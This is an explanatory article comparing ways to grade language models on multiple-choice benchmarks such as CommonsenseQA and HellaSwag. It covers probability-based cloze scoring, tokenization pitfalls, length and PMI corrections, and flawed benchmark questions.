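# Scoring Language Models by the Probability of the Correct Answer, Compared with Judging Their Generated Text

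## Two ways to grade a multiple-choice answer

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Researchers compare models by testing them on the same benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple choice. Each item has a question and a few options, one of which is labeled correct in the dataset. This option is called the gold answer, and the others are called distractors.

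Multiple-choice questions are popular because free-form answers are hard to grade automatically. People can word a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. A fixed list of options avoids it, because a simple program can check which option was chosen.

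A language model doesn't tick a box as a pupil does, so on a multiple-choice question the evaluator still has to find out which option it chose. The evaluator can have the model write an answer and judge the text, or can read the probability the model assigns to each option without having it write anything. These are different measurements, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what the model computes.

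### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, and others are pieces of words, so a rare word may take up three or four of them. Given the tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, the model computes a raw score, or logit, $\ell_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

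$$P(x_n = v \mid x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_w \exp(\ell_w)}$$

The model outputs only that list of probabilities. One run over a text produces such a list at every position, including positions where the text already contains the next token. An evaluator can therefore look up the probability the model assigned to each token of a sentence someone else wrote, as scoring by probability requires.

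Writing text needs a further procedure called decoding, which picks one token from the list, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. Suppose that after the words "The sky is" a model gives 0.6 to "blue", 0.3 to "clear" and 0.1 to "grey". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it produces "blue" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "clear" turns up in about three runs out of ten. Most systems also have a setting called temperature, $T$, which controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy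 decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a more probable text. Suppose "a" has probability 0.5 as the first token and its most likely follow-up has probability 0.3, while "the" has probability 0.4 and a follow-up with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "a" and produces a two-token text with probability 0.15, although the one starting with "the" has probability 0.36.

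Models also differ in how they continue a question. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a bare question with a second one, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers train most models further on instructions and suitable replies until they reliably answer questions. These instruction-tuned models are the kind used in chatbots. Base and instruction-tuned models compute next-token probabilities in the same way.

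Biderman and colleagues see probability-based scoring as especially useful for base models and for small or weak ones, which may rank the options sensibly but fail to write a usable answer. In favour of judging the text, they point out that text is what people get from a model. Evaluators sometimes have to judge the text, because many companies that sell access to their models withhold the probabilities or reveal only a few of them.

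### CommonsenseQA

Commonsense questions suit a comparison of the two approaches because the answers are short and require no specialist knowledge. *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 12,247 such questions. Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a database of 32 million triplets, each linking two everyday concepts by a named relation, as in (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). They removed triplets with vague relations such as RelatedTo, concepts of more than four words, or two concepts spelled nearly the same, which left 236,208.

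They then grouped the triplets so that each group had one source concept and three target concepts, all in the same relation to it. One group had "river" as its source and "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" as its targets. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote a question for each target that made the other two targets wrong answers. For "bridge", a worker asked where to stand on a river to watch the water fall and stay dry. Each question then received two more wrong answers, one from ConceptNet and one written by the worker. In the bridge question these were "stream" and "bottom". With five options, blind guessing scores 20%.

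Distractors this close to the correct answer account for much of the difficulty. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random ConceptNet concepts, their best model's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%.

In a fairly lenient quality check, two other workers tried each question, and it was kept if at least one picked the gold answer. To measure human performance, Talmor and colleagues gave each of 100 random questions to five new workers and took the majority vote, which was right 88.9% of the time. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is roughly six points either way, so people usually quote the figure too precisely.

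The models of 2018 scored far lower. The best two, after extra training on the benchmark's own questions, were Google's BERT-large at 55.9% and OpenAI's first GPT at 45.5%. A weaker baseline was an early case of grading by probability. Talmor and colleagues took a language model with no training on the benchmark, attached each option to the question, and counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The model scored 25.3%, or 26.1% when they reworded the most common kinds of question as statements ("Wall is usually next to a door").

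Those numbers are now out of date. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the gold answer 84.3% of the time on a sample of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 87.4% for people. When a model is that close to human performance, it is reasonable to ask how many of its remaining errors are due to flaws in the questions.

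### Faulty questions

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) audits HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark in which the model must pick the right ending for a short description from four candidates. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked all 10,042 questions in the public validation set against a list of faults. Two people checked a subsample, and overall they agreed with Gemini about as often as with each other.

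In 68.6% of the questions, the distractors contain typos or bad grammar. In 85.1%, at least one distractor is absurd in itself, such as the advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". More than one option is correct in 8.0% of the questions, and the gold answer is not the best option in 1.1%.

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the question text and ran ten models on the endings alone. About 68% of the predictions stayed the same, and on 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending. A HellaSwag score therefore partly measures how well a model spots clumsy writing. The effect of deleting the question varied on other benchmarks. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it. On Winogrande, where the model must work out what an ambiguous reference points to, its score fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is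 about chance level for two options.

That audit left out CommonsenseQA, but two other groups have examined it. Palta and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of each option in 125 of its questions without seeing the other four. In 28 of the questions (22.4%), the highest-rated option was not the gold answer. Many of these questions were ambiguous or had options that did not fit them. People who saw all five options together matched the gold answer on 70.4% of these 28 questions and 92.6% of the rest. GPT-4 matched it on 59.3% and 92.0%, respectively. With only 28 questions in the first group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is hard to dispute.

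*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions against 19 rules that educators apply to exam questions. Ten models averaged 77% on the questions that broke two or more rules and 89% on the rest. The overall average was about 78%, so the questions that broke fewer than two rules must have been a small minority. One faulty question printed in the paper asks where to get something woollen that nobody can wear, and its options include both a fabric store and a clothing factory.

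How much this matters depends on the use of the score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on the original and repaired versions of four commonsense benchmarks, not including CommonsenseQA. With one exception, the repaired versions largely preserved the ranking of the models, and they predicted performance on eight other tasks no better than the originals did. Balepur and colleagues pooled twelve benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, and found that dropping the badly written questions moved some of their ten models by up to two places. A large gap between two models on CommonsenseQA would probably remain if the faults were fixed, but a gap of a point or two might not. A score of 90% may already be close to the most that the questions allow.

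### Three procedures and an invented example

Gevers and Daelemans graded answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, while Balepur and colleagues had each model write its choice because they consider the probability of the first answer token too brittle to rely on. Both approaches are in everyday use, commonly through three procedures.

In cloze scoring, the model sees the question without the options. The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of each option's text as a continuation of the question, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, and compares the results. In letter scoring, the model sees the question with lettered options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes text, and the evaluator extracts an answer from it and grades that answer.

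An example will help to keep them apart. Everything in it is invented: the question, the two models and the numbers. The question is "Where do you keep clean plates?", the gold answer is "cupboard", and every answer counts as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple. Neither model sees the options. After the question, the models assign these probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
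| dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| cupboard (gold) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| table | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| sink | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| oven | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each column adds up to less than one because the model spreads the rest of its probability, 0.34 in model A and 0.52 in model B, over answers outside the list. None of those answers gets more than 0.09 in either model.

Suppose two models are asked where clean plates go, and the correct answer is "cupboard". Under greedy decoding both write "dishwasher", so an evaluator who reads only the text marks both wrong and cannot tell them apart. But model A gives "cupboard" ten times the probability that model B does, while the two models' probabilities for each of the four distractors are identical. Scoring the probability of the correct answer captures this difference, which may mean that model A knows more about where clean plates go.

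## How an answer option gets its probability

In the plates example every answer was a single token, so an evaluator could read its probability directly from the next-token probabilities the model computes after the question. Real options are often longer. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes the CommonsenseQA question "Unlike young people, older people can do what?", with options such as "grow shorter" and "talk to each other". Cloze scoring has to turn each phrase into one number.

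### Adding up the tokens

The evaluator first builds the prompt. This can be the bare question, or the question in a template such as "Question: Where do you keep clean plates? Answer:". The evaluator then appends the first option and runs the model once over the whole text. The list of probabilities at the end of the prompt includes the option's first token. The list one position later includes its second token, given the first, and so on to the end of the option. The evaluator takes the logarithm of each of these probabilities and adds them up. For a prompt $x$ and an option $a$ made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the log-likelihood is

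$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product and avoids extremely small numbers. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every option and takes the one with the highest sum as the model's answer.

Suppose the dataset worded the gold answer to the plates question as "kitchen cupboard", which is two tokens. (This drops the earlier assumption that no answer outside the list had a probability above 0.09.) Model A gives "kitchen" a log-probability of -2.0 after the question, and "cupboard" a log-probability of -0.2 after "kitchen". The sum is -2.2, a probability of about 0.11. "Dishwasher" has a probability of 0.30, a log-probability of -1.2, so it gets the highest score.

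Model A also got the question wrong when the gold answer was just "cupboard", which scored -1.6. The longer wording nearly halves the gold answer's probability, leaving it just ahead of "table", which scored -2.3. An extra token can never raise the sum, because a log-probability is never above zero. Evaluators often correct for length and wording, as the next section explains.

The uncorrected sum gives the probability that a text sampled from the prompt begins with the option. A note by EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes it less exactly as the probability that the text contains the option. Nothing in the sum marks where the option ends, so the 0.30 for "dishwasher" also covers texts that continue with "rack". If one option begins another, as "kitchen" begins "kitchen cupboard", the shorter one can never score lower.

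The same run also shows whether greedy decoding would have written the option word for word. As Biderman and colleagues explain, the evaluator only has to check whether each of the option's tokens was the most probable at its position. For model A, "dishwasher" passes this check and "kitchen cupboard" fails at its first token.

### Where the prompt ends

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model runs. Evaluators usually tokenize the prompt and the option separately and join the results, but this can produce different tokens than tokenizing the whole text at once.

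*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how tokenizing a prompt and its continuation separately can lower the probability a model gives the text. The example uses a small Llama model, a deliberately contrived prompt that ends in "natural language processin", and the continuation "g". When the two are tokenized together, the text ends in the single token "processing", and the model gives the whole string a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸. When they are tokenized separately, the probability is 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 30 million times lower. In the training text "processing" was always one token, so a prompt ending in the tokens "process" and "in" is strong evidence that the word is something else.

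A space at the end of the prompt can distort an answer option's probability. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " cupboard", including the space, is one token. If the template ends in "Answer: " with a trailing space, the option has to start without one, and that split is rare in training data. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end makes the model's continuation depart from the proverb.

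The solution is to put the space at the start of the option instead of the end of the prompt. Lee and colleagues start every option with a space, and the software that Biderman and colleagues maintain moves any trailing spaces from the prompt to the option. This removes most of the problem in English, because tokens rarely run from one word into the next. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. When they asked models to repeat a sentence but ended the prompt at one of these boundaries, the probability of the correct next token fell by about four orders of magnitude. Cloze scores on a Chinese version of CommonsenseQA would therefore need more care than scores on the original.

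### Templates and worked examples

The rest of the prompt also affects the score. A base model won't necessarily follow a bare question with an answer, so evaluators often put example questions with their correct answers before the test question.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on CommonsenseQA. Their cloze prompt was the bare question, without even the word "Answer:" after it, and they divided each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. They drew the worked examples at random and averaged over five draws. These are the accuracies, in percent, for three of the base models they tested:

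| Worked examples | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 45.9 | 47.2 |
| 1 | 47.7 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 61.4 | 72.3 | 75.2 |

Giving the 8-billion-parameter Llama model one solved example raises its score by 20 points. A single question can hardly teach it that much about everyday life, so most of the gain probably comes from showing it what an answer looks like. One example also widens the largest model's lead over the smallest from 8 points to 21. On HellaSwag, where the model continues a passage and needs no hint about the form of the answer, the same Llama model scored between 77% and 79% however many examples it received.

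Some evaluators choose cloze scoring to avoid worked examples. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cloze scoring for base models on CommonsenseQA, on the grounds that they usually need examples before they can answer with an option's letter. That is a fair reason to choose it over letter scoring, but the table suggests that a model's CommonsenseQA score without examples can be far lower than its score with one example.

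Even the punctuation between the examples can affect the score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators and changed nothing else. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between the best and worst separators was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 40 points for the 70-billion one. These were instruction-tuned models that saw the options and wrote their answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cloze scoring, but it is still a good reason to publish the exact prompt.

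If no template is obviously right, an evaluator can check which one gives the steadiest scores. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 two-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their training text. They looked for set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Set-ups with five worked examples beat those with none in 70% of paired comparisons. Set-ups with a single prompt wording won only 37% of their comparisons with set-ups that combined several wordings.

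These criteria favor stable scores, but a stable score may still measure the wrong thing, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They found that two defensible set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. The set-ups differed in five ways, including whether the model saw the answer options, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

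### What it costs

Scoring a question with $K$ options takes at most $K$ runs of the model, and often fewer. Biderman and colleagues point out that the run for any other option also gives the probability of a one-token option, which is already in the list at the end of the prompt. In the plates example, one run is enough, even though the gold answer, "kitchen cupboard", has two tokens. The evaluator runs the model over the question followed by "kitchen". The list after the question gives the probabilities of "dishwasher", "table", "sink", "oven" and "kitchen", and the list after "kitchen" gives the probability of "cupboard".

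Generating text takes one run of the model per token, and the runs must happen in sequence. A short answer such as "dishwasher" needs only two runs, one for the word and one for the end marker, but models often write more than the answer. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) converted benchmarks that call for written answers into multiple-choice questions. They timed both versions on three models of roughly one to seven billion parameters, using a single graphics card.

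On average, trivia questions took 30.5 minutes when the model generated answers and 2.3 minutes when it scored options. For programming problems, which have long answers, scoring cut the time from 115 minutes to less than one, a 131-fold speedup. Math word problems sped up only about twofold, from 14.8 minutes to 7.1, because the model had to process a full worked solution and a prompt with five examples for every option.

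Scoring only the gold answer is faster still, taking 1.5 minutes for the trivia questions. But Hangya and colleagues found it a poor guide to how well a model writes answers. On trivia, the gold answer's log-likelihood tended to fall during training while the written answers improved. Scoring the distractors as well takes an extra minute, which seems worthwhile.

### From Winograd schemas to a shared tool

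In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) used this method on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," they replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and took the version to which the model gave a higher probability as its answer.

They scored the sentences in two ways. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. Partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the substitution, here "is too big", given everything before them. Partial scoring compares the same words for both candidates, so it doesn't directly penalize a candidate for being long or rare. On 273 schemas, one of their models got 56.4% right with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring, where guessing gives 50%. That gap is only about seven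 questions, which is weak evidence that partial scoring is better. Fourteen models combined reached 63.7%, 11 points above the previous best. In a CommonsenseQA question, the option comes last, so no shared words follow it and cloze scoring has to use the option itself.

Two years later OpenAI made the approach routine with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the evaluators put solved examples in the prompt, typically as many as would fit, and then added the open question. They compared the likelihood of each possible completion, using likelihood per token for most tasks. With partial scoring and no solved examples, GPT-3 got 88.3% of the same 273 schemas right, although its training data contained some of them.

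OpenAI described the procedure in some detail but did not release the code, and other groups wrote their own versions. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three programs that score models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The programs gave the same models widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, is meant to prevent this. Each benchmark comes with a default prompt and scoring rule, which a user can change in a configuration file. Every model connects through the same interface, which takes in text and returns either generated text or a log-likelihood. Tokenizing happens on the model's side. Researchers can report the task and software version so that others can run the same test. For multiple-choice tasks, the harness reports accuracy based on the plain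 sum of token log-probabilities as "acc", along with a version corrected for length.

Developers can also train their models to fit a shared default format. Biderman and colleagues report that some did this for a public leaderboard that ran on the harness, matching its format down to the separators between parts of the prompt.

New benchmarks still use this procedure. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) introduce 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each, all newly written by professors. For models with downloadable weights, they used the harness to score each option by its log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens, and gave no worked examples. They argue that this scoring avoids errors in extracting an answer from generated text and gives the same result on every run. They had no access to the probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet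 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they showed those models the options, had them write the number of their choice, and counted any badly formatted reply as wrong.

The best downloadable model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9%. Those two scores come from different procedures, and on CommonsenseQA, changing only the prompt moved scores by far more than this 1.5-point gap.

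## Correcting for the length and wording of answers

The plain sum of log-probabilities can favor an option for reasons unrelated to the question. It penalizes longer options, and it favors common phrases because a model gives them more probability after almost any prompt. In the plates question, part of the gap between "dishwasher" and "kitchen cupboard" may exist only because "kitchen cupboard" is longer and rarer.

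### Three corrections

Evaluators can divide an option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, $m$, which gives the average per token:

$$\frac{\log P(a \mid x)}{m}$$

They can also divide by its number of characters, $c$:

$$\frac{\log P(a \mid x)}{c}$$

Some count bytes instead of characters. In English text the two are nearly the same, because a character usually takes up one byte.

The remaining correction compares the option's log-likelihood after the question with its log-likelihood after a neutral prompt $u$, such as the bare word "Answer:".

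$$\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid u)$$

This difference, called the pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the option's probability. A phrase that is probable after any prompt gains little probability from the question.

Suppose that after "Answer:" alone, model A gives "dishwasher" a log-probability of -6.0 and "kitchen cupboard" -9.0. Leaving the other three options aside, the scores are:

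| Score | dishwasher | kitchen cupboard (gold) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | **-1.2** | -2.2 |
| Average per token | -1.2 | **-1.1** |
| Average per character | **-0.12** | -0.14 |
| PMI | 4.8 | **6.8** |

The question makes "dishwasher" about 120 times as probable as it was after the neutral prompt, and "kitchen cupboard" about 900 times, so PMI picks "kitchen cupboard", the gold answer. The per-token average also picks it, narrowly. The per-character average picks "dishwasher", because "kitchen cupboard" has twice as many tokens but only 1.6 times as many characters. Model A is marked right under two rules and wrong under the other two, although its probabilities after the question are the same in every row.

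The averages need no extra computation, but PMI needs another run of the model for the neutral prompt. The corrected scores are also no longer log-probabilities. As Qian and colleagues note, turning a PMI score back into a "probability" can give a number above 1, such as the 900 above. This is harmless for ranking the options, but it matters for reporting how much probability the gold answer received.

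### Where the averages go wrong

The per-token average depends on the tokenizer. Suppose another model gives "dishwasher" the same log-probability of -1.2 but splits it into "dish" and "washer". The average becomes -0.6, which is higher than the -1.1 of "kitchen cupboard", so the two models give different answers even though their probabilities are identical. For this reason, EleutherAI leaves the per-token average out of its evaluation harness and bases the harness's length-corrected accuracy, "acc_norm", on bytes.

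Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, argue that this objection to the per-token average does not matter, because the average only has to rank the options within one question, and the tokenizer is the same for all of them. They add that averaging by character favors "yes" on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the word has one more letter than "no". That is a fair criticism, but the tokenizer still matters when an evaluator compares two models that split words differently. The models compared in *FineWeb2* (2025) all shared a tokenizer, so the researchers could use the per-token average without this problem.

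Averaging can also correct too much. Once a model has the first part of a phrase, the rest is often nearly certain. In the example, "cupboard" after "kitchen" has a log-probability of -0.2, and tokens like this one pull the average up. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives a clear case from grammar tests in which small models chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. When the singular took two tokens and the plural took one, the singular had the higher average at every point after early training. Scoring these verbs by their average would therefore favor the singular even in sentences that need the plural.

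Chizhov and colleagues found a related effect in HellaSwag, a benchmark of story and how-to endings. As endings got longer, the raw sum fell, as expected, but the averages per token and per byte rose. Their main explanation is that the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict and later ones get easier as context builds up, so longer endings have better averages. Length differences are common enough for this to matter, since in half of the questions the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest.

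With the per-token average, the small model Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of the questions right when the gold answer was the longest option and 59% when it was not. Chizhov and colleagues also suggest that HellaSwag's machine-written distractors are often shorter than the real endings. But the gold answer is the longest option in only 23% of the questions, about what chance would give, so this can't explain much, and a preference for long endings probably does little to raise the overall score. The preference helps on some questions and hurts on others, which makes the score a noisier measure of common sense.

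Results on other benchmarks are mixed. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, the per-byte average unexpectedly gave most models lower accuracy than the raw sum on tasks whose options differed slightly in length. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, the per-character average often beat the per-token average on HellaSwag and PIQA, but some of the trained models did better with the per-token average.

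### Surface form competition

A correct answer usually has several wordings, and dividing by length does not correct for this. Model A gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.20 and "kitchen cupboard" 0.11, for a total of 0.31, slightly more than the 0.30 it gives "dishwasher". But the dataset lists only one wording of the correct answer, so cloze scoring counts only that wording's probability and ranks "dishwasher" higher.

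In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect and illustrated it with a CommonsenseQA question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", and the distractors include "Puddle". A model that understands the question may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and give "Whirlpool bath" less than "Puddle".

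Their remedy was PMI with a neutral prompt suited to the task, which for CommonsenseQA was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is also improbable after those words, so subtracting the neutral score cancels much of the penalty for its rarity. They needed such a prompt because a model's estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly. OpenAI had used a similar correction for GPT-3 on three benchmarks, with the neutral prompt "Answer:" or "A:".

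Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 13 datasets, some of which had more than one part, giving 16 tests in all. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, with no worked examples. PMI gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, its closest rival was the per-token average, which was best or joint-best on 19%. These are the CommonsenseQA accuracies, in percent:

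| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Neutral prompt only | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 15.9 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 17.4 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 50.3 |
| 13 billion | 16.4 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 58.5 |
| 175 billion | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The "neutral prompt only" column shows the accuracy of ignoring the question and picking the option with the highest probability after "? the answer is:". This accuracy is below the 20% expected from guessing, so the gold answers tend to be somewhat less common phrases than the distractors. A raw sum therefore puts the gold answer at a disadvantage on this benchmark, which PMI removes. PMI's gain over the raw sum shrinks from 11.5 points for the smallest model to 5.7 for the largest.

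PMI did badly on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with PMI, 57.6% with the raw sum and 77.2% with the per-token average. Holtzman and colleagues explain that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange in themselves. PMI discounts how probable an ending is on its own, which removes evidence that those endings are wrong. They also suggest that the per-token average often works because tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency. The number of tokens in a phrase is therefore a rough guide to how rare it is, and dividing by that number does a little of what PMI does.

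To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, they used COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. A typical item asks whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored words were then the same for both candidates, so other wordings could not take probability from only one of them. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-likelihood from about -16 to about -20, although the answer was just as good. In the reversed order, both versions scored about -12.

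The overall results on COPA are less convincing than this example. If competition were lowering the raw sum's accuracy, that accuracy should rise when the items are reversed. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The largest model scored 85.2% with the raw sum on the original items, 83.6% with the raw sum on the reversed items, and 89.2% with PMI on the original items. Holtzman and colleagues attribute PMI's advantage over the raw sum on reversed items to the more natural phrasing of the original items. If they are right, the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of phrasing.

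A model that predicts text from right to left can score the question given the answer without any rewriting. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example. Asked "Who barks?", an ordinary model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so it picks "cat". A right-to-left model might give the question a probability of 0.9 given either "dog" or "puppy" and 0.4 given "cat", so "dog" would beat "cat".

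### More probability on the options, but not always more accuracy

Holtzman and colleagues judged their remedy by accuracy, which could have risen for other reasons. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a more direct measure. For each option they imagined the set of all its synonyms, and defined the amount of competition as the probability of those sets minus the probability of the listed wordings. Nobody can list every synonym, so the exact amount is unknowable. But it can't exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options:

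$$\text{competition} \le 1 - \sum_{a} P(a \mid x)$$

Competition can't have changed the model's answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two highest-scoring options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 is left, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45. In the plates question, the five options total 0.57, so 0.43 lies outside the list. That is more than the 0.19 gap between "dishwasher" and "kitchen cupboard", so competition could have changed the answer.

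Wiegreffe and colleagues then raised the probability that models gave to the options by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. They tested six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and MMLU. Three were base models and three had further training, mostly on instructions. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers.

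Accuracy did not consistently rise with the probability that models put on the answer options. Two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the options. Across the prompts for CommonsenseQA, the rank correlation between accuracy and this probability was about -0.9 for these two models and about -0.6 for two others. It was strongly positive only for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, and FLAN-T5's training data included CommonsenseQA.

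Accuracy depends on how the options rank by probability, and a prompt can raise the probability of all of them without changing their ranking. On MMLU, adding the question to the prompt raised the total probability on the options by about 3 points on average but raised accuracy by about 12. Listing the options had a large effect on the total probability and a much smaller one on accuracy.

PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, as in the 2021 results. It generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which did best when they saw the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and listed options without PMI for instruction-tuned models. They had no matched pair of models to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, so their advice for instruction-tuned models may reflect how capable those models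 were as much as how they were tuned.

They also found that PMI has a weakness, because it replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions. Picking the option with the highest PMI is equivalent to picking the one that makes the question most probable. If an option is a good answer to many questions, its probability is divided among them, so its PMI for each one is lower.

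### Newer models

Gu and colleagues tested the corrections on 15 base models with one to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They used cloze scoring with five worked examples. The average accuracies, in percent, show how much the best rule depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
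| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |

PMI was the best rule for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and the per-character average was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On CommonsenseQA, PMI beat the raw sum by less than two points on average, much less than it did for GPT-3. The worked examples may explain some of the difference, because they show the model what kind of wording to expect. PMI was not the best rule on CommonsenseQA for any of the four strongest models. Llama 3 8B, for instance, scored 69.9% with PMI and 74.2% with the per-character average.

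OLMES prescribes one correction per benchmark, usually the one that gave the highest accuracy. It uses PMI for CommonsenseQA and the per-character average for HellaSwag. Other papers, such as *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), assign the corrections in the same way. A fixed choice makes scores comparable, but choosing by accuracy assumes that the correction with the highest score also measures the model best. The HellaSwag results give reason to doubt that, because the averages also favor long endings.

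In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested the rules without that assumption. They trained English and Spanish models on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish models. If the models learned the same facts, a fair rule should give them the same score on translated versions of a benchmark.

None of the scoring rules removed the gap between the English and Spanish models. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the English model with one billion parameters led the Spanish one by 5.3 points with the raw sum, 5.9 per character, 8.0 per token and 4.4 with PMI. PMI gave the smallest gap but also the lowest scores, with the English model at 61.2% compared with 71.6% under the raw sum. When the same two models wrote their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The test assumes that translation preserved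 the facts, but a second English model, trained on text translated into Spanish and back, was similarly sensitive to wording.

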